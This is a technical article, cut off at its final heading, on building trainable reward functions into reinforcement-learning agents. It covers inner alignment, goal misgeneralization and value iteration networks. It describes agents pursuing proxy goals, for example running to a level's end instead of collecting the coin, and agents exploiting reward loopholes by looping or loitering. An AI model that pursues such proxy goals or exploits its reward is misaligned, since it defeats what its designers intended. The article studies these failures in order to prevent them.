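# Trainable reward functions built into an agent's network: design choices and failure modes

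## The idea of building a trainable reward function into an agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error, and its reward function is the formula that scores what it does. The formula normally stays outside the agent. Training software uses its scores to adjust the agent, and the finished agent runs without it. With a trainable built-in reward, the designers write the formula into the agent's own neural network and leave some of its numbers adjustable, so that training changes them along with the rest of the network. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested this in December 2019. The hope was that a network already containing a good copy of the reward would end up pursuing something close to that reward, including in situations that training never covered. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, but researchers have built a fair number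 of systems that share some part of the design, and most of the evidence comes from those.

### Reinforcement learning on a small map

A grid world is about the simplest setting in which the idea makes sense. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which the agent stands on one square of a map and can move up, down, left or right. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move, so taking extra steps lowers the total reward.

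The agent's position, together with the map, is the *state*. The four moves are the *actions*. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state; in modern systems it is usually a neural network, and θ stands for its adjustable weights. A policy that looked only at the next reward would do badly here, because all safe moves pay the same until the goal is one step away. Training therefore aims at the *return*, which adds up all the rewards still to come and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

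$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect of the discount. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. On the grid, with the same γ, a ten-move route to the goal has a return of about 0.83 and a twelve-move route about 0.79. Wandering for ever has a return of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, which is as bad as falling into a hole. The two are equal only because of these particular numbers, but the example shows that a small constant reward at each step can matter as much as the large rewards. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy.

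The policy improves by gradient steps, small changes to θ in whichever direction raises the expected return J. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, write the basic rule as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more likely, and the return G scales it. Moves that came before a high return become more likely, and moves that came before a fall into a hole become less likely.

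The reward enters this rule only as a number inside G. The network never receives the formula that produced the number, and any other formula that gave the same numbers would produce the same gradient. Textbook conventions slightly obscure this. In one diagram in Murphy's overview, the agent computes its own rewards by checking its state against a goal, while in the formal definition a few pages later, the environment sends them. The policy network doesn't have to contain the reward formula in either version. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, arguing from the same mechanism that reward shapes the computation inside a network during training, and that the trained network will probably not come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake.

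### Two rewards that training cannot tell apart

Hubinger's question starts with an agent that receives only samples of its reward. Let r be the true reward, which the designers want maximised, and let r′ be another function that agrees with r on every sample the agent meets in training but differs elsewhere. The agent gets identical updates whichever of the two the designers had in mind. For example, if the goal is in the top-left corner of every training map, "+1 at the goal" and "+1 in the top-left corner" yield the same data, and only a map with the goal somewhere else separates them.

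The odd part is that the designers often hold r in full. They wrote the code. They then use it purely as a device for generating samples, and throw away the information that would settle which function they meant. (Knowing r does not make learning pointless, as Hubinger pointed out: the rules of Go are no secret, and finding good moves is still hard.)

This happens in practice. CoinRun is a platform game in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end and then moved it. The agents mostly ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), defines two rewards, R, which gives 1 for collecting the coin, and R′, which gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end. After 200 million training steps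 on 100,000 generated levels, the follow-up's standard agent picked up a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often agents pick up coins incidentally, did so in 55.50%. The small difference could come merely from the standard agent dying or getting stuck less often.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this problem. Their example is a mouse in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Some mazes are harmless because every policy that is optimal for the corner is also optimal for the cheese. In others, which they call distinguishing, some corner-optimal policy falls more than an amount C short of the best possible cheese return. If returns lie between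 0 and 1, a policy that always heads for the corner loses nothing in harmless mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, the fraction of training mazes that are distinguishing. Real training stops a little short of the optimum. If it tolerates an average loss of ε, where ε is at least α, the corner policy can pass as a solution. In deployment, where distinguishing mazes make up a larger fraction β, its average return can then fall more than βC short of the best possible.

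In Hubinger's case, where α = 0, the result holds even under perfect optimisation (ε = 0). The theorem shows only that the objective does not exclude the corner policy, not that training will find it.

Which of the candidates a network settles on seems to depend on things its designers did not choose. In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike describes a maze experiment in which an agent trained on yellow gems had to choose between a red gem and a yellow star. It consistently chose the star, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found mostly the reverse, with shape tending to influence choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, with a reward of +1 at the target and −0.1 per step otherwise, then tested them on pairs of objects in 276 environments.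 One score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training had constrained those preferences.

Brown and Young also trained most of these agents in two stages, each with a different target, and preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to install a goal early and have it last. However, their agents had no explicit reward component, and an unintended goal could presumably persist in the same way.

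A more direct remedy is to search for situations where r and r′ disagree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this works. An adversary picks the mazes that make the agent's shortfall largest, so it keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent follows the cheese. The designers must be able to generate such mazes and trust the reward in them. Code for r can score any state it is given, but someone still has to come up with the states. When a commenter suggested something similar under the 2019 post, Hubinger replied that designers might not be able to sample all the relevant points, since they may not know what deployment will look like.

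### Inner alignment, as far as the proposal needs it

Six months before the post, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had introduced terms for this kind of failure. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through network weights. If the resulting network also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is Greek for below, as the opposite of "meta"). *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the network's search objective match the training objective. For example, an agent that learned in mazes with only red doors might search very capably for red things rather than for doors.

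Not every network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, and a network can likewise score well using only learned reflexes. The looser term *internal objective* covers whatever a trained agent's computation actually selects actions to achieve. A network made only of reflexes has no obvious use for a built-in reward, so the proposal is useful only if the network does some searching or training can push it towards searching.

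A toy case in Leike's essay shows the appeal of building in a reward function. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options. Instead of a reward, it sees a list of measurements o, while the training software computes the reward r = f(o) without showing it to the agent. To do well on new sets of options, the network has to learn its own approximation of f, which is usually implicit in the weights, where people cannot easily inspect it. If the range of measurements changes, the approximation may go wrong even though the agent still chooses skilfully according to it. If the designers have f as code, they could put f into the network so that the network need not approximate it, though the network might not use it.

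### What Hubinger proposed

Hubinger asked how a known reward function could be used to train a deep network, other than by evaluating the function on samples, and listed six possibilities. One was to use interpretability tools to find how the network represents the reward, and then force that representation to match the actual reward function. Another was to fine-tune a language model to map natural-language descriptions of reward functions to optimal actions, and a third did the same with mathematics or code. The other three built the reward function itself into the agent.

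Hubinger credited the simplest of these to Nevan Wichers. It places a differentiable copy of the reward function inside the network during training, so that the network can query it on any input. A function is differentiable if one can compute how its output changes with small changes to its input, which gradient training requires. If the reward is smooth, the network could query its gradients too. A later addition to the list borrows from MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. In this version, the agent learns everything the planning needs except the reward, which the designers supply explicitly.

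The trainable version goes as follows.

1. Express the reward as a differentiable function with tunable parameters.
2. Put "a bunch of copies" of it in the network.
3. Train the network without freezing those parameters, or freeze them for the first steps and then unfreeze them.

Hubinger called this specific implementation "pretty janky". The basic idea was to bias the network towards learning an algorithm that includes an objective similar to the actual reward. Matthew Barnett and Rohin Shah replied sceptically.

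On the grid world, a built-in reward of this kind could be

$$R_\eta(s) = \eta_1\, g(s) + \eta_2\, h(s) + \eta_3\,(1 - g(s) - h(s)),$$

where g(s) is 1 on the goal square and 0 elsewhere, and h(s) does the same for holes. The reward parameters η start at (1, −1, −0.01), which reproduces the true reward exactly. In Wichers's version they stay there. In Hubinger's, a gradient step may turn the −1 into −0.6 or the −0.01 into −0.03 if that improves performance in training.

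Hubinger gave no argument for using a trainable reward instead of an exact copy. A plausible reason is that gradient descent can bypass a frozen block whose output arrives in an awkward place or at an awkward scale, and learn a substitute goal elsewhere in the weights. A block that can adjust is easier to integrate into the network. However, r and r′ do equally well on the training data, so nothing in the data moves η back towards r once it starts to drift. How far it can drift depends on the formula. With g and h fixed, no setting of the three trainable numbers can turn "the goal" into "the top-left corner", but if g is itself a trainable detector, the built-in reward can make the same mistake as any other network.

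Several copies of the reward function would make sense if the network has to score several imagined future states in one pass, but Hubinger did not say what the copies should take as input or whether they share one η. If each copy has its own η, a single agent could end up with several slightly different rewards.

### Where a trainable reward can act

Existing systems use their built-in trainable reward functions for quite different purposes, so a result about one use may not hold for another.

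In a *planner-read* design, the agent uses the built-in reward in each decision. A planner module within the network computes which actions lead to high built-in reward and passes its results to the policy. The clearest example is the value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues. One part turns the picture of the map into a grid of rewards. The next sweeps over that grid repeatedly to compute how good each square is, given its neighbours, and the output layer chooses a move from those values. Training gradients run back through the planner and into the reward. Tamar and colleagues remark that the learned rewards are "not necessarily the true rewards" of the task; it is enough that planning with them produces good moves. In an earlier design from 2010, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, Sorg and colleagues took a fixed lookahead planner and tuned only its reward, by gradient ascent through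 the planning process.

Zheng and colleagues' agent has a *policy-training* reward. The agent consists of a policy with weights θ and a separate reward function with parameters η. The sum of the reward function's output and the task's reward trains the policy, while training adjusts η so that the updated policy earns more of the task's reward. The agent uses only the policy to choose actions, so deleting the reward function after training would not change its behavior.

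A *shared-weight judge* has no separate η. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompted a language model to judge its own output and used its verdicts as rewards in further training. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action and uses it in choosing that action. During training, software converts the assessment into +0.1, 0 or −0.1 and, for part of the run, adds it to the environment's reward, which is typically 1 for success at the end and 0 before then. Since the same weights produce both the assessment and the action, any update that changes how the agent acts can also change how it judges. Hubinger's idea also depends on starting from a copy of the true reward, which these judges do not do.

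Hubinger's 2019 proposal belongs with the planner-read designs because the copies sit inside the network that chooses the actions, and that network is still trained on the true reward, sampled in the ordinary way. However, none of the proposal's three steps builds a planner, a module that reads the copies and works out which actions would score well. Gradient descent would have to form one around the copies, and it might just as easily leave them unused. The MuZero-style suggestion does include a planner, but Hubinger did not say that its reward should be trainable. The closest available evidence for the trainable version therefore comes from value iteration networks, and it applies only if a planner forms.

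## Writing the reward as a differentiable function

Writing the reward as a differentiable function, the first step of Hubinger's trainable version, is harder than it looks because reward code consists largely of tests. For example, the code might add 1 if the agent is within half a metre of the goal, and subtract something if the agent drops the key before unlocking the door. A test's output jumps from one value to another, so its slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, which leaves gradient descent with no useful gradient.

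Whether the reward must be smooth depends on which derivative training needs. In the grid-world formula, the derivative of the reward with respect to η₁ is g(s), the indicator for the goal square, so training can adjust the goal's value even though g is a hard test. Smoothing is necessary when a trainable number is part of the test, such as the half-metre threshold, when gradients have to pass through the reward into the layers that computed its input, or when the network uses the reward's slope. Hubinger's post *What are some non-purely-sampling ways to do deep RL?* mentions this last option for smooth rewards.

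### Weights on hand-written features

If the true reward is already a weighted sum of features, as on the grid, the designers can copy its weights so that the built-in reward starts out identical to it. A person can still interpret each weight, for example as the penalty for falling into a hole. Training can change the reward or penalty for events that the features detect, but it cannot add new kinds of event.

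Changing only the values in a reward function can be enough to make an agent behave badly. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, write rewards as programs in which an engineer fixes the structure and leaves some numbers as holes. In one of their tasks, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key and a penalty of 0.6 for dropping it. If the penalty falls to 0.4, the agent gains 0.1 each time it picks the key up and drops it, so it can keep doing this forever instead of going to the goal. Zhou and Li therefore let the engineer attach constraints to the holes, for example that none may exceed the reward for reaching the goal. Such constraints are easy to write when each parameter has a name but much harder to enforce on a neural reward, which is one of their reasons for using programs.

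Zhou and Li fill the holes by sampling candidate programs and looking for one whose optimal behaviour resembles an expert's demonstrations, rather than by differentiating the program. More recent systems also avoid differentiating the reward. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a language model proposes the structure of a reward program for a robot, and Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs only scores, sets its numbers. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a language model to combine simple checks, such as whether an answer is correct or well formatted, using weights and mathematical operators. They train a policy on the resulting reward, then use the policy's validation score to train the language model. The "differentiable" in the title refers to the language model's updates. These systems show that readable rewards can work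 on fairly complicated tasks, but they don't show what happens when gradient descent changes the weights inside an agent.

According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), rewards written as programs are relatively interpretable and easy to modify, but they depend on reliable access to the state. A reward built into the network has the same dependence. For example, the original code may read a key's position directly from the simulator, but a copy inside the network has to get it from a layer's output. If that output gives the wrong position, the reward will be wrong even if the formula was copied exactly.

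### Smoothing a threshold

Suppose the true reward pays 1 when the agent comes within 0.5 of the goal and nothing before then, and the episode ends on arrival. The usual smooth replacement is a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1:

$$R(d) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.5 - d}{\tau}\right)$$

Here d is the distance to the goal, and the temperature τ sets how gradual the rise is. As τ approaches 0, the curve approaches the original step. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), a paper on rules for predicting events, smooths tests of whether a number lies in an interval in the same way. For a condition with several parts, one can multiply the sigmoids.

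A low temperature keeps the reward accurate but leaves almost no gradient away from the threshold. Raising it provides a gradient there by rewarding the agent for merely being near the goal.

| τ | Size of the slope at d = 2 | Reward per step at d = 2 | Reward per step at d = 1 | Reward at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
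| 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

With τ = 0.1, the slope at d = 2 is too small to learn from, since the noise in training would swamp it. With τ = 1 the slope is fine, but four steps of waiting at d = 2 earn 0.73, more than the 0.62 paid at the goal. An agent that maximises this reward never arrives. (If the episode continued after arrival, standing at the goal would pay 0.62 a step and the agent would have no reason to wait outside.)

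τ = 0.3 looks like a reasonable compromise until the agent gets closer. At d = 2, even waiting for ever earns only about 0.67 with a discount of γ = 0.99, which is less than the 0.84 at the goal. At d = 1, however, six steps of waiting are enough to beat the goal.

If the agent moves in whole units, d = 1 is the closest it can stand without arriving. Since σ(−x)/σ(x) = e⁻ˣ, waiting there for ever is worse than arriving only if

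$$e^{-0.5/\tau} < 1 - \gamma.$$

For γ = 0.99, this requires τ below about 0.109, which makes the slope at d = 2 at most about 0.000009. In this example, no single temperature gives both a usable gradient at d = 2 and the right optimal policy. Continuous movement makes the problem worse, because the agent can stop just outside the threshold, where the smoothed reward is close to 0.5 at any temperature.

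Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, give a general bound on the gap. They start from requirements in a formal logic, such as "always keep the torso above this height and eventually reach that speed", and replace each threshold test with a sigmoid of slope parameter 1. For a single test whose input stays at least ς away from the threshold, their theorem says that the hard and smoothed returns, both between 0 and 1, differ by less than

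$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\beta}{1-\sigma(\varsigma)}},$$

where β is the discount applied in rewarded states. With β = 0.99 the bound is 0.40 at ς = 5 and 0.005 at ς = 10. As in the waiting example, tiny payments matter because they can accumulate over about 1/(1 − β) steps. For several tests, the theorem raises 1 − σ(ς) to the number of tests, so adding tests tightens the bound. That looks too optimistic. The proof counts only the case where every test comes out wrong at once, and a single wrong test can be enough to trigger a reward.

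Bozkurt and colleagues ran experiments on a cart-pole and three legged robots, in a simulator that supplies derivatives. Two algorithms that send gradients through the reward learned near-optimal cart-pole control within 20 million steps. Of the two standard algorithms that use only the reward's values, SAC failed in all five runs and PPO in one, even after 100 million steps. With the hard reward, the gradient-based algorithms performed much worse, mostly below PPO and SAC, and learned no reasonable policy on two of the robots. PPO and SAC each did equally well with either version of the reward.

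Smoothing helps systems that differentiate the reward with respect to its input, as planners often do, but it may not help others. A reward used to train a policy, like Zheng and colleagues', needs only the derivative with respect to its parameters η. Bozkurt and colleagues used a fixed reward in their experiments, so their results bear on whether smoothness is needed but not on what happens when the thresholds can change.

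Designers can also start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but the network may come to rely on the smooth version. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, studied policies written as smoothed programs and found that hardening a program after training can discard branches and parameters that training had optimised, which lowers performance. To prevent this, they add a penalty that pushes the program towards a nearly discrete form during training. A smoothed reward could plausibly have the same problem. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest replacing the sigmoid with a straight ramp clipped at 0 and 1, but have not tried it. A ramp steep enough to give no reward at d = 2 would remove the incentive to wait there, but its slope there would also be zero.

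Smoothed logic can therefore get close to a hard true reward but not start exactly at it. Its parameters can still be read as thresholds and temperatures. Training can shift the thresholds without introducing new concepts, but changing a temperature can change which behavior is rewarded. In the example above, moving τ from 0.1 to 1 turns a reward for arriving into a reward for loitering. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes reward code, the prompt requires a separate named temperature for every reward component that the code transforms, so making all the named numbers in such code trainable includes the temperatures. It seems safer to keep the temperatures on a fixed schedule.

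### A fitted network, or a correction to the original

Designers can avoid smoothing the reward by hand if they fit a neural network to the true reward. Since they have the code, they can label as many states as they like. The fit is still approximate, and it can be badly wrong on kinds of state that nobody thought to sample, which brings back the problem of r and r′. A reader can't interpret the individual weights, and further training can turn the network into almost any other function.

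Further training may also go badly. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, taught a simulated robot arm to press a button. They first learned a neural reward from demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on preferences between pairs of behaviours. Success levelled off at 20%. When they instead kept the first reward fixed and trained a separate network to add a correction, success reached 100%. They attribute the failure to the abrupt change of training objective. The comparison covers one task, and the starting reward came from demonstrations rather than code, but a network fitted to r and then unfrozen would undergo a similar change of objective.

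The corrected form is

$$R_\eta(s,a) = r(s,a) + c_\eta(s,a).$$

The reward can be written as the true reward plus the output of a correction network. This sum starts exactly at the true reward if all the weights in the network's last layer start at zero. The true reward term stays readable, but the correction does not. Zheng and colleagues also add a learned reward to the task's reward, scaling the learned reward by a multiplier between 0.003 and 0.05 in their Atari experiments. They start the learned reward's parameters, η, at random values, so their sum does not begin exactly at the task's reward.

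The limit on the correction determines how far training can move this form of reward. Cao and colleagues scale the fixed reward to a standard deviation of 1 and keep the correction between −1 and 1. In one test, they reversed the sign of a sensible hand-written reward before adding the correction. The robot still reached 100% success, because training produced a correction that undid the reversal. This is desirable under their assumption that the fixed reward may be wrong and the preferences are right. But if the fixed reward is the true one, a correction this large can overturn it.

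*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more selective limit, pushing the correction towards zero on comparisons where the hand-written reward already matches people's preferences. It too assumes that the starting reward is flawed. In Hubinger's case the starting reward needs no repair, and the correction would only make it easier for the network to use, so the limit can be much tighter.

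If the correction never exceeds b in size, it changes the return of any policy by at most b/(1 − γ), so a policy that is optimal for the corrected reward can fall short of the best true return by at most 2b/(1 − γ). On the grid, with γ = 0.99, b = 0.03 is too large. The correction could raise the reward for an ordinary move from −0.01 to +0.02. Wandering forever would then earn 2, while a ten-move route to the goal would earn about 1.09. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.1, b could be at most 0.0005, and a correction that small may not help the network much.

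### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

That guarantee is based on the worst case, where the correction favours the wrong policy at every step. Some much larger changes are harmless. For example, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is zero wherever an episode ends, and replace the reward with

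$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra terms over T steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

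If the episode ends at step T, then Φ(s_T) = 0. If it never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

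Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward carries this guarantee. Klassen illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 per move and gets 100 at the goal. If each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and back is worth +2 − 1 = +1, so going round in circles earns more than reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 at each step towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3, and the round trip is worth −2, the same as without the bonus. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

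The requirement that Φ be zero at the end of an episode also explains why adding a constant to every reward can be unsafe. Adding 0.03 to every reward on the grid lets the agent gain by wandering, as the correction did. If episodes never end, the same constant is harmless because every policy collects it forever.

The theorem applies to policies that maximise the full return, which an agent with a built-in reward may not do exactly. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead still counts the last potential, multiplied by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so shaping can change its choice. This can be useful, because if Φ equals the optimal value function, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best action. Scaling the reward also changes the behaviour of an agent that samples actions from a softmax of their values. When two actions differ in value by 0.1, a softmax with temperature 1 picks the better one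 52% of the time, and multiplying the reward by ten raises this to 73%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that softmax policies based on optimal values are unchanged by shaping but not by scaling.

Skalse and colleagues also identify changes to a reward that are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and neither outcome gives any reward. Adding a reward of +10 when the action leads to A and −10 when it leads to B leaves its average reward at zero. If the probability of A rises to 60%, the average becomes 2. They prove that two rewards with the same averages in one environment can have averages that differ by any amount in another, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Scaling and shaping do not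 have this weakness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities and starting states. This robustness matters because the built-in reward is supposed to help in situations that training did not cover.

### Why distance between parameters is a poor measure of drift

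The distance between a built-in reward's current parameters and its original ones doesn't show how much the optimal policy has changed. On the grid, the original parameters were (1, −1, −0.01). Training could multiply them all by ten, giving (10, −10, −0.1), a distance of about 12.7, without changing the optimal policy. Changing only the last parameter to 0.02 would move them just 0.03, but the optimal policy would then be to wander for ever.

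Shaping has a similar effect. If the formula had a fourth feature, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), changing its weight from 0 to 50 would not change the optimal policy. Reordering the hidden units of a neural reward, along with their connections, can also produce a parameter vector that is far from the original but computes exactly the same function.

A better comparison of reward functions first removes differences in scale and shaping, as some of the measures used to test trained agents do. A plain penalty on parameter distance would be large for the harmless rescaling on the grid and very small for the change that makes the agent wander.

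## Connecting the reward to the agent's decisions

A built-in reward can affect behaviour only if another part of the network supplies it with states to score and the scores influence the choice of action. Designers can leave this connection to gradient descent, as in Hubinger's three steps, or build it themselves as a planner module.

### Queries from any layer

In Wichers's version, one layer would output a vector in the format that the reward expects, such as a position on the map, and the reward block would turn it into a number for later layers to use. This helps only if the vector describes a state that the agent could reach and the later layers compare the scores of different actions. Neither is true at the start of training, because the weights are random, so the vectors are meaningless and the reward's output is noise. Gradient descent may well shrink the weights on that output before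 the network learns to produce useful vectors.

Looking several moves ahead is harder. Scoring the four neighbouring squares takes four queries, which can run in parallel, but there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten moves. Most of that work is redundant, because many sequences pass through the same square and the best way to continue from a square doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A 16×16 map has only 256 squares, so ten sweeps over the map, with 2,560 updates in all, can replace the million sequences. Tamar and colleagues built this shortcut into their network, whereas a network with free queries would have to discover a similar one during training.

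### Value iteration as a neural network

Value iteration is a standard planning algorithm. It starts with a rough value for every state and improves the values repeatedly:

$$Q_n(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s'), \qquad V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a).$$

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and Q is the value of taking a in s. Tamar and colleagues noticed that, on a grid, each round of value iteration resembles a layer of an image-recognition network, which slides small filters over a picture and then takes maxima. They based their value iteration network (VIN) on this similarity.

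1. A small convolutional network turns the picture of the map into a *reward map*, with one number per square.
2. For each action, a 3×3 block of weights called a kernel slides over the grid and combines the rewards and current values of nearby squares into an action value. A sensible kernel for "right" puts a weight of 1 on the right-hand neighbour's reward, 0.99 on its value and 0 on everything else.
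3. The largest action value at each square becomes that square's new value.
4. The new values go back into step 2 together with the same reward map. This happens K times.
5. An output layer takes the action values at the agent's own square and converts them into probabilities of moving in each direction.

Suppose four squares in a row, A, B, C and the goal, have rewards of −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 1, and all values start at 0. After one repetition, C has a value of 1 because a step to the right reaches the goal. After two, B has −0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.98, and after three, A has 0.96. Each repetition extends the goal's effect on the values by one square, so if the goal is L moves away and the number of repetitions, K, is less than L, the agent's choice cannot depend on where the goal is. Tamar and colleagues used K = 10 for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28.

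Every step is differentiable, so training can backpropagate the error in the chosen move to the reward map. A maximum passes the gradient only to the highest-valued action, so the gradient follows the planned route. With the kernels described above, a small increase δ in the reward of the k-th square on a route raises the value of the route's first move by γᵏ⁻¹δ. If training makes that move more likely, it raises the rewards along the move's route and lowers those along the routes of competing moves. Squares that are on none of these routes receive no gradient.

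Most of the grid-world VIN's trainable weights are in the network that produces the reward map. That network has roughly 4,000 weights, while the kernels have only about 180.

Tamar and colleagues trained some VINs to imitate shortest paths on 5,000 random maps and others by reinforcement learning, with the +1, −1 and −0.01 rewards of the grid example. They compared each with a plain convolutional network that had no planner. These are the success rates on new maps:

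| Training | Map | VIN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Imitation | 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| Imitation | 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% |
| Reinforcement | 8×8 | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| Reinforcement | 16×16 | 82.5% | 33.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to Hubinger's proposal because its training signal was a sampled true reward. On those maps, the plain network did far worse than the VIN despite getting twice as many training iterations. In the imitation experiments, the plain network predicted single moves almost as well as the VIN (a loss of 0.13 against 0.11 on 28×28 maps), but its mistakes more often made the whole route fail.

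Tamar and colleagues also tested a VIN on a harder input, overhead photographs of Mars. They trained it on routes that avoided steep slopes, without giving it the slopes' locations. It succeeded on 84.8% of routes, compared with 90.3% for a planner using a classifier trained on the true slopes. The VIN had therefore learned most of the obstacle detection from the routes alone.

Tamar and colleagues plotted the reward their network learned for the grid world. It was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which matches the pattern of the true reward, even though the network was trained by imitation and received no rewards. This is encouraging, though the training maps had goals in random places, which ruled out a reward for one particular corner.

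### A reward that makes up for the planner's mistakes

The learned reward also resembles the true one partly because of the particular task. A VIN's kernels are the same at every square, so in the planner's calculations "right" moves the agent to the right even when a wall is in the way. Tamar and colleagues note this limitation and report that the network still planned successfully by shaping the reward.

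With the grid's usual rewards, an n-move route to the goal has a return of 2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. If the goal is three moves away through a wall and nine moves away around it, the returns are 0.96 and 0.85, so this planner picks the route through the wall. To make it choose the right move, the shaping learned in training has to give the wall square an extra penalty of about 0.12, even if the true reward has no penalty for bumping into walls.

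An exact copy of the true reward can be the wrong reward for an imperfect planner. If designers insert one and then unfreeze it, training will tend to change it because the change improves performance on the training maps. The distorted reward may then be wrong for a task with the same goal but different obstacles.

The compensation was also incomplete. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked whether it rated every legal move above every collision. It failed in 24.6% of states. The agent also got stuck at squares valued higher than all their neighbours. Ishida notes other ways a VIN departs from true value iteration. It attaches rewards to squares rather than moves, so it cannot directly penalise a particular move, and it uses separate kernel weights for rewards and values, so the two can spread across the map by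 different rules. Ishida's own planner, CALVIN, has a separate component that predicts whether each move is possible, and it failed in 1.6% of states.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, changed the kernels instead. Their network computes a different kernel for every square from the local patch of the map, so it can represent a wall blocking movement without using the reward. They also trained the network to output the right move from intermediate repetitions, which let them increase K to 5,000. On 100×100 mazes with shortest paths of 1,200 to 1,800 steps, it succeeded 88.65% of the time, while the original VIN never succeeded on paths longer than 600 steps. On 35×35 mazes with paths of up to 100 steps, the new network succeeded 100% of the time and the original 68%.

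This much stronger planner computes its reward with a filter applied to one square at a time, so the reward is just a weight for walls, a weight for the goal and a constant. That is nearly the same formula as R_η on the grid. At least in mazes, a planner with good dynamics apparently doesn't need a complicated reward, and a simple one leaves much less room for η to become something other than a reward. Success rates alone can't show whether the three numbers end up closer to the true reward.

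### Gradient ascent on a plan

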